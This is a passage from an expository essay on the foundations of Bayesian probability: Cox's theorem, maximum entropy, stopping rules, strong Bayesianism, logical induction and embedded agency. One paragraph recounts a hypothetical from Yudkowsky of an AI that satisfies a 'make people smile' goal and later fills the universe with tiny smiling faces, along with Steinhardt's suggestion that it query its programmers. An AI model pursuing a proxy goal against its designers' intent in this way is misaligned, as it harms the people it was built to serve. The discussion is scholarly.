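The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected this way of counting because it seems to make learning impossible. If the premise is only that each raven is black or not black, the next raven has a probability of 1/2 of being black, however many black ones have been seen. Van Horn replies that Carnap left out the background information. He adds propositions about the hidden proportion of individuals with a given property, which make every proportion equally probable at first. After ten black ravens in a row,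 the probability that the next is black is then about 11/12. Different propositions would give a different number. Van Horn proves that a given premise determines the probabilities, but he does not show which premise to write, and he leaves open whether propositions can express all of people's background information.

### Whether one number is enough

Terenin and Draper, like Cox and Jaynes, assume that a single real number measures each belief. Halpern points out that any two beliefs must then be comparable, because real numbers are ordered. For example, a person must consider life on Europa more plausible than a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, less plausible, or equally plausible. Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival approach, measures uncertainty with intervals instead. According to Halpern, Jaynes conceded in an appendix to the 1996 draft that plausibilities without a complete ordering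 might be a reasonable alternative.

Even if each belief gets a single number, the result depends on which functions are allowed for F. Jaynes excluded the function that takes the smaller of two plausibilities, but allowing it makes a different theory possible. *The Geometry of Knowing*, a paper from April 2026, requires only that F never decrease. It derives possibility theory when F takes the smaller plausibility, and ordinary probability when F multiplies the two and the plausibilities of exclusive propositions add.

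Van Horn, in contrast, proves, rather than assumes, that all plausibilities are comparable and can be represented by real numbers. The proof relies heavily on his fourth requirement. He shows that a reasoner with only the values "false", "unknown" and "true", who calls everything that the premise does not settle "unknown", meets the first three requirements but breaks the fourth. If all this reasoner knows is that a die has six faces, they call both "it will land on 1" and "it will land on 1 or 2" unknown, though the second must be more plausible. Someone who uses intervals and knows nothing about the die could likewise give both statements the whole range from 0 to 1. Van Horn would say that this throws away information, since the second statement is true in every case where the first is, and in others too. A defender of intervals could reply that one may know this without expressing it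 in the measure of belief, and so reject the fourth requirement and with it the proof that plausibilities must be real numbers.

Many recent papers cite the theorem without mentioning these difficulties. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) credits Cox with proving that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, provided that beliefs are real numbers, agree with classical logic in cases of certainty, and come out the same under equivalent lines of reasoning. Halpern's twelve propositions meet all three conditions. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which is about proof in court, relies on Cox and Jaynes in a similar way. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) lists the product rule among the intuitive requirements and derives Bayes's theorem from it. The derivation is correct, but it assumes the product rule, which Cox had set out to prove.

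### Propositional and predicate logic

Jaynes described the rules of probability as "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. David Chapman, in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, objects that Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic, which treats each statement as an indivisible unit. When mathematicians say "logic", they usually mean predicate logic, which also describes objects and their relations. Chapman's example is "every vertebrate has a father":

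∀x: vertebrate(x) → (∃y: father(y, x))

In words, for every x, if x is a vertebrate, then there exists a y that is the father of x. Since Edward is a vertebrate, predicate logic lets one infer that he has a father. In propositional logic, the general claim and the claim about Edward are just two different statements. Chapman thinks Jaynes never understood the distinction, although Cox had been explicit about it.

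Chapman also asks how evidence about individuals should change belief in a general claim. If DNA tests suggest that Edward has two fathers, how much less should one believe that no vertebrate has more than one? He considers this outside the scope of probability theory. An online reply, *Probability Does Extend Logic*, treats the general claim and its rival as two models and compares them with Bayes's theorem. For example, if the prior odds are 999 to 1 that no vertebrate has two fathers, and such a test result is ten times more probable if some do, the odds fall to about 100 to 1. Chapman was wrong to say that probability has nothing to offer here. But finding the likelihoods requires working out what each general claim implies about Edward, which uses predicate logic.

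In a written response, Van Horn conceded Chapman's main point, that probability does not extend predicate logic. He said that Jaynes, who was not trained in mathematical logic, had failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people use predicate logic to build mathematical models of the world and work out their properties, then use probability to reason about which model is right.

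The concession matters less for finite problems. Van Horn describes how to remove "for all" and "there exists" when the list of individuals is fixed. With three animals, a, b and c, "a has a father" becomes "a is a's father, or b is, or c is", and "every animal has a father" joins three such statements with "and". Propositional logic can handle the result, however long it gets.

Infinite domains are harder. If every proportion of black ravens is again equally probable at first, the probability that all of N ravens are black is 1/(N + 1), and it rises to 11/(N + 1) after ten black ones are observed. This is about one in 91,000 for a million ravens and approaches zero as N grows, so no finite number of observed black ravens would make the general law credible in an infinite domain. A reasoner can avoid this by giving the law its own prior probability, as the online reply does with its models,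 but Cox's theorem does not determine how large that prior should be.

Chapman wrote that a general theory combining probability and predicate logic was out of reach. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, has since constructed a system that contains ordinary predicate logic as a special case. He assigns probabilities to sets of possible structures, each consisting of objects and the relations between them, and proves that his nine rules of inference yield exactly the conclusions that hold in all such models. This shows that probability can be extended to predicate logic, but it does not establish the uniqueness Jaynes claimed, because Swanson starts from modern probability theory and looks for the logic that matches it. Chapman thinks Cox was probably right in practice, since he knows of no similar system that works better.

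### Maximum entropy

Cox's axioms cover only how to calculate one probability from another, as *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) points out. Where symmetry could not supply the first ones, Jaynes used maximum entropy. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The entropy H is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. The rule is to choose the distribution with the largest H among those that fit what is known.

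In Jaynes's standard example, all one knows about a die is that its average roll is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions fit. The die might land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, but to assume this would be to assume that the other four faces never come up. Its entropy is only 0.69, using natural logarithms. To find the maximum, one has to maximise H while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1 and the mean at 4.5. The solution has the form

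pᵢ = rⁱ / (r + r² + … + r⁶)

so each face is r times as probable as the one before. A mean of 4.5 requires r to be about 1.449, which gives:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

This distribution has an entropy of 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. It favours the high faces just enough to produce the required mean, and gives every face some probability.

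### Learning the mean as evidence

A Bayesian normally learns by conditioning, which means updating a prior to a posterior. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy can give the same answer as conditioning on a constraint such as "the mean is 4.5" only in a useless special case. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) goes through their proof for a die.

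Before learning the mean, the reasoner gives each face a probability of 1/6. Under the rules of probability, this must equal the average of the probabilities the reasoner might hold after learning it, weighted by how likely each mean is. Suppose the reasoner expects to learn that the mean is either 4.5 or 2.5, with equal probability. Maximum entropy gives the probabilities in the table for 4.5 and the same ones in reverse order for 2.5. Their average is about 0.20 for faces 1 and 6, 0.16 for faces 2 and 5, and 0.14 for faces 3 and 4. None of these is 1/6, so the reasoner has broken the rules of probability.

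The average probability for each face can be 1/6 only if a person is certain beforehand that the mean will be 3.5. For any other mean, the maximum-entropy probabilities lie on a curve that bends upwards. An average of such curves also bends upwards, so it cannot have the same height at all six faces. Friedman and Shimony thought the required certainty absurd, since a person who knows only that a die has six faces has no reason for it.

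Jaynes's account of the rule suggests one answer. If maximum entropy only supplies the starting probabilities, it need not agree with conditioning on a mean that the reasoner had no earlier opinion about. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes maximum entropy an additional principle that does not follow from the rules of probability.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to connect maximum entropy with conditioning in 1985, and Yu defends his approach. A statement about the mean is not an event in a single roll, so Skyrms uses a larger space of possibilities, made up of long sequences of rolls, and treats every sequence as equally probable. He then only has to condition on the evidence, which means discarding the sequences whose average is not close to 4.5. As the remaining sequences get longer, the proportion of each face in them approaches its maximum-entropy probability.

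In that larger space, Friedman and Shimony's certainty follows from the law of large numbers, by which almost all long sequences average close to 3.5. Yu argues that this is harmless, because in an infinite space an event with probability 1 can still fail to happen. He adds that if it is an objection, it applies equally to every other way of enlarging the space, so conditioning could never incorporate this kind of information.

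Yu's defence removes the contradiction, but it depends on a strong prior. Treating all sequences as equally probable means being certain that the die is fair and that its rolls are independent. The probability that a thousand such rolls average 4.5 or more is less than one in 10⁷⁷. Anyone who saw this would conclude that the die was loaded, just as Jaynes's inspector should suspect an unlisted fault after fifty bad parts. A reasoner who allows for loaded dice from the start can condition on the average in the usual way. The resulting probabilities will depend on which kinds of loading seemed plausible beforehand, and will not generally match the table.

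## Whether Bayesian probability is a sufficient guide for scientists and artificial agents

People who accept a repaired version of Cox's theorem can still ask how much it helps scientists interpret data or helps people design artificial agents. Jaynes's 1990 paper gives a case in which Bayesian and frequentist statisticians disagree about the same data.

### Two researchers with the same results

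Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals, and each cures 70 of 100 patients. One had decided beforehand to treat exactly 100. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and meant to continue until he had shown a cure rate "definitely greater than 60%". A LessWrong post, *A Look Inside a Frequentist*, names them George and Bessel. Jaynes asked whether their results should lead to different conclusions and thought they should not. Yudkowsky, who opened *Beautiful Probability* with the same story, thought so too.

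Their reason is that the likelihood ratio is the same. If each patient independently has a probability p of recovering, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has a probability of p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰. George could have reached his total through any such sequence, Bessel only through those that would not have made him stop earlier. Bessel therefore has fewer possible sequences, but their number doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when one compares two cure rates. For 70% against 60%, both men get

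(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

Frequentists often use a p-value instead, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. The p-value depends on what else the experiment could have produced, so it depends on the stopping rule, which determines when the experimenter stops collecting data. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives an example with fruit flies. A researcher catches nine flies with white eyes and three with red, and tests the hypothesis that the two colours are equally common. If the plan was to catch twelve flies, the p-value is 0.07. If the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is 0.03. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher rejects the hypothesis only under the second plan. But the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that three-quarters of flies have white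 eyes, against the hypothesis that half do, is about 4.8 under both plans.

Jaynes thought it absurd that the conclusions drawn from an experiment should depend on why the experimenters stopped it. On that view, a dozen physicists who agreed to end a shared experiment for different private reasons would have to publish different conclusions from the same data.

Frequentists care about the stopping rule because every look at the data is another chance to reject a true hypothesis. A researcher who tests a true hypothesis at the 5% level after every patient is certain to reject it eventually if the trial can continue indefinitely. *A Look Inside a Frequentist* compares Bessel's result to 99 failed experiments followed by a success. The post favors likelihood ratios for reporting a finished experiment but finds p-values useful for comparing designs beforehand.

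### How far a determined researcher can mislead

Jaynes repeated an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage that an honest zealot cannot reach just any conclusion by continuing long enough. Suppose hypothesis T is true and R is a rival chosen in advance. The average likelihood ratio for R, over the possible results x of the next observation, is

Σ P(x | T) × P(x | R)/P(x | T) = Σ P(x | R) ≤ 1

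The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are at best fair. Whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping, the chance of ever reaching £k is at most 1/k. So if the true cure rate is 60%, Bessel's chance of ever getting evidence as strong as 8.7 to 1 for 70% is at most 1 in 8.7. If the true rate is 50%, 70 cures in 100 would favour 70% by about 3,700 to 1, and his chance of ever getting evidence that strong is at most about 1 in 3,700.

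The bound applies only to a rival hypothesis chosen in advance. A cure rate of 70% fits 70 cures in 100 better than any other rate, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence. A Bayesian would spread the prior over all the rates that the researcher might have picked. If the rival hypothesis makes every rate from 60% to 100% equally probable, the ratio falls from 8.7 to about 2.4. If the range is 0% to 100%, the ratio is about 1, and the data are no evidence against 60%. Spreading the prior corrects the exaggeration, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on a prior.

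Selective publication is a more common problem. A commenter on *Beautiful Probability* imagined a researcher who treats 100 patients at a time, discards any trial with a disappointing result and starts again. Suppose this researcher publishes the first trial with at least 70 cures. One will turn up eventually whether the cure rate is 60% or 70%, so the only evidence about the rate is how far the result exceeds 70. Among trials with at least 70 cures, exactly 70 occurs about 40% of the time if the rate is 60%, and 16% if it is 70%. A published result of 70 cures therefore favours the lower rate, by about 2.6 to 1. Bayes's theorem corrects for this selection only if the reader's model includes it. A Bayesian who doesn't know about the discarded trials will think the data favour the higher rate by 8.7 to 1.

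Fletcher objects even when researchers report everything. Suppose either 50% or 60% of flies have white eyes, and a researcher catches flies until the evidence favours 60% or they have caught seven. If the true figure is 50%, the evidence will end up favouring 60% about 73% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if the plan were to catch just one fly. Fletcher argues that experiments of such different reliability should not count equally when they yield the same data.

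A Bayesian can reply that these errors are frequent but tiny. The misleading ratio is never more than 1.2 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind, whereas seven red-eyed flies would favour 50% by almost 5 to 1. This seems a good answer for somebody deciding what to believe. But a regulator who approves every drug that passes some threshold has more reason to care how often a trial design lets bad drugs through. Fletcher notes that both sides care about reliability when designing experiments, and disagree only about whether it affects the evidence afterwards.

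### Whether good methods work by approximating Bayes

Yudkowsky claims that methods work only to the extent that they approximate the exact Bayesian calculation. This is a form of strong Bayesianism, the view that probability theory gives the only correct rules for all reasoning under uncertainty. In the LessWrong essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt (2014) says he once held a similar view and gradually gave it up.

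One argument that Bayesian probability is a sufficient guide is the complete class theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, for any decision rule some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt objects that the theorem doesn't identify that Bayesian rule. A rule can also be terrible even if no other rule does better in every possible world. Always guessing that a treatment's cure rate is 60% is an example, because no rule beats that guess when the rate is exactly 60%.

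His main example is online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns from each result. Imagine someone who bets on horses after seeing the bets of N advisers. The bettor gives every adviser an equal weight at first and divides each bet according to the weights. After each race, the bettor multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning. If losses per race lie between 0 and 1, and η is well chosen, then after T races the bettor's total loss exceeds that of the best adviser by at most

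√(T × ln N / 2)

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 322, or 0.03 per race. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the races and would hold even if an enemy fixed them. But it is only relative to the best adviser, so if all the advisers do badly, the bettor will too.

Steinhardt points out that this method is sometimes Bayesian updating. If η is 1 and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability an adviser gave to the actual result, then e^(−loss) is that probability, and the bettor is multiplying weights by likelihoods. Other loss functions give different updates. The example therefore has some of the Bayesian structure Yudkowsky expected, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone's prior to be right.

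Steinhardt also describes a problem in which only a few of many possible factors affect the data. An exact Bayesian calculation would have to consider too many combinations, but a standard method that penalises the total size of the coefficients almost always finds the right factors. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayes was meant as a "coherent background epistemology", and that its role here was to define what the algorithm should look for. He would change his mind if a set of rules gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. Steinhardt had not claimed that, so the two were partly arguing about different things.

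They also disagreed about AI safety. Yudkowsky doubted that guarantees based on past performance would cover an AI that makes people smile by making them happy until it becomes able to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Steinhardt suggested letting the AI ask its programmers, for a small penalty, whenever it was seriously uncertain. He conceded that his sketch lacked detail, and said the same of Yudkowsky's Bayesian alternative, an AI that would ask its programmers about ambiguities in their goals. He added that a Bayesian prior gives the danger of a sudden change a low probability but does not remove it.

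*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) argues that coherence, meaning obedience to the rules of probability, is less important than getting the right answer. For example, a physicist might believe that gravity accelerates falling objects at about 5 metres per second squared, give or take 1, and measure it with an error of about 1. After one measurement, the physicist's 95% interval extends about 1.4 either side of the midpoint between 5 and the measured value. The true figure is 9.8, and the interval will contain it only about 2% of the time, even though the physicist has followed Bayes's theorem perfectly. A Bayesian would fairly blame the prior, but coherence alone doesn't rule that prior out.

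The post also challenges Yudkowsky's treatment of linear regression. His Bayesian version requires every slope to be equally probable. No probability distribution can meet this requirement, because the slopes extend to infinity and their probabilities could not add up to 1. A very wide prior comes close, but the post expresses doubt that this is why regression works, since statisticians can prove its merits without mentioning a prior.

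In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), Yudkowsky explained that he had not meant Bayes as a recipe. A maze has a shortest path whether or not anybody can find it, but someone with a poor memory may do better to keep one hand on the left wall. It would be foolish for them to leave the wall for even one turn along the shortest path, because they could end up circling a separate block of walls. Yudkowsky granted that it is useful to think in terms of tools as well as laws. But this example also raises a difficulty for his earlier claim. If a step closer to the ideal can leave a limited reasoner worse off, resemblance to the ideal is not always a good measure of a method.

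Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, argues that an ideal Bayesian would teach people little about thinking, because it works out what would happen in every possible universe and compares the results with its observations. He likens it to a machine that looks up the best action for every possible input in an enormous table. The machine would behave perfectly for a million years, but people would learn little about thinking from studying it.

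Ngo also invents a conversation in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore her old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already taken account of it; to worry about evil demons, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis; and to stop making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making them. Bob, a Bayesian, has to talk her out of each idea. Ngo concludes that the useful advice, such as starting from base rates and updating often, should be judged on its own merits.

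A commenter gave a counterexample from work. A large company's spelling checker combined a prior with evidence, though nobody there remembered this, and two exponents in the code differed with no Bayesian justification. The commenter investigated and found that the company was testing the program partly on its training data. Fixing this improved the checker considerably. This is one person's account, but it shows how knowing the Bayesian ideal can help find a mistake.

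### Doubt about mathematics

Limited computing power causes a deeper problem for Jaynes's robot. Most people have no idea what the 87,653rd digit of π is, and would give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows why a perfect Bayesian cannot assign that probability. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so the two statements are logically equivalent. The robot must give equivalent statements the same plausibility, so it must be certain of both. If the digit is not a 7, the robot must give the claim a probability of 0.

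Soares states the problem in MIRI's guide: "Probability theory assumes logical omniscience." A logically omniscient reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. A real reasoner may know exactly how a complicated machine works but not have had time to deduce where it will drop a ball. Soares calls such a reasoner logically uncertain. Jaynes drew on Pólya's study of how mathematicians judge unproved conjectures, but his robot cannot be uncertain about mathematics.

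One proposed solution is to ignore an implication until somebody proves it. This permits a probability of 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer it to 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, wanted a principle that would give sensible probabilities before anyone finds a proof.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices every day. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

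Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, and a share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader can sell one share for each new digit and pay out $1 on about one in ten. The trader then makes an average of 40 cents a share, and its total profit grows without limit. If the price were always 3 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless an efficient strategy can predict the digits better. Such a strategy would make money until the prices reflected its predictions.

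The algorithm includes more traders over time. Each day it sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, which helps explain why Garrabrant told students to learn fixed point theorems.

The criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. On any given day, a logical inductor's beliefs may contradict one another, and someone with more computing power could win money by betting against it. Its beliefs become fully coherent only in the limit of unlimited time. Garrabrant and colleagues still want conditional probabilities to follow Bayes's theorem approximately, and they cite Jaynes's book for the argument that the theorem handles uncertainty about the physical world. They call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently, may take extremely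 long to reach good beliefs and doesn't select which questions to work on. Ngo suspects that his objections to ideal Bayesians also apply to logical inductors, though he is less sure.

Logical uncertainty does not meet the test that Yudkowsky set for Steinhardt, because it disappears with unlimited computing power. But every real agent has limited computing power, and an agent that must reason about other programs or its own future conclusions has to do so while still logically uncertain.

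### Agents inside the world they reason about

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate description of it, and the truth is not among her hypotheses.

This can do lasting damage to Bayesian learning. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40%. Each head adds about 1.8 decibels of evidence for 60%, and each tail removes the same amount. The total never settles, so the reasoner will repeatedly become almost certain of one false hypothesis and then the other. Jaynes's inspector could solve a similar problem by adding a hypothesis about a badly broken machine. Emmy can add hypotheses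 too, but never the complete truth, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she will need to update in ways that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework.

Emmy also has trouble choosing. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then 0. To find what would happen if she took the $5, she has to divide by that probability, which gives 0/0.

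Using proofs instead of probabilities can be worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. One statement it could try to prove is "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because logicians count an "if" claim as true when its condition is false, and the program did not take the $10. The program can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem (1955), it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

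Jaynes's robot avoids these difficulties because it only judges propositions and doesn't have to predict its own choices, so they aren't errors in his theory of inference. They do show how much an agent needs beyond that theory.

Demski reconsiders updating itself in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A Bayesian update treats the evidence as certain. Jeffrey was uncomfortable with becoming 100% sure of anything, and proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose Jaynes's factory inspector sees a part in poor light and becomes 80% sure that it is defective. The probability that the box came from the worst machine would be 1/6 if the part were certainly bad, and 2/27 if it were certainly good. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average:

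0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 2/27 ≈ 0.15

Demski presents radical probabilism as a generalisation of orthodox Bayesianism. It still measures belief with probabilities and allows Bayesian updates, but does not require every change of belief to be one. A follower of Jaynes could answer that the inspector should update on the proposition "the part looked bad in this light", which is certain. That answer works well enough for the factory, but it is less convincing when people change their minds after thinking harder about what they already knew, because the ordinary rules assume they had already worked out all the consequences.
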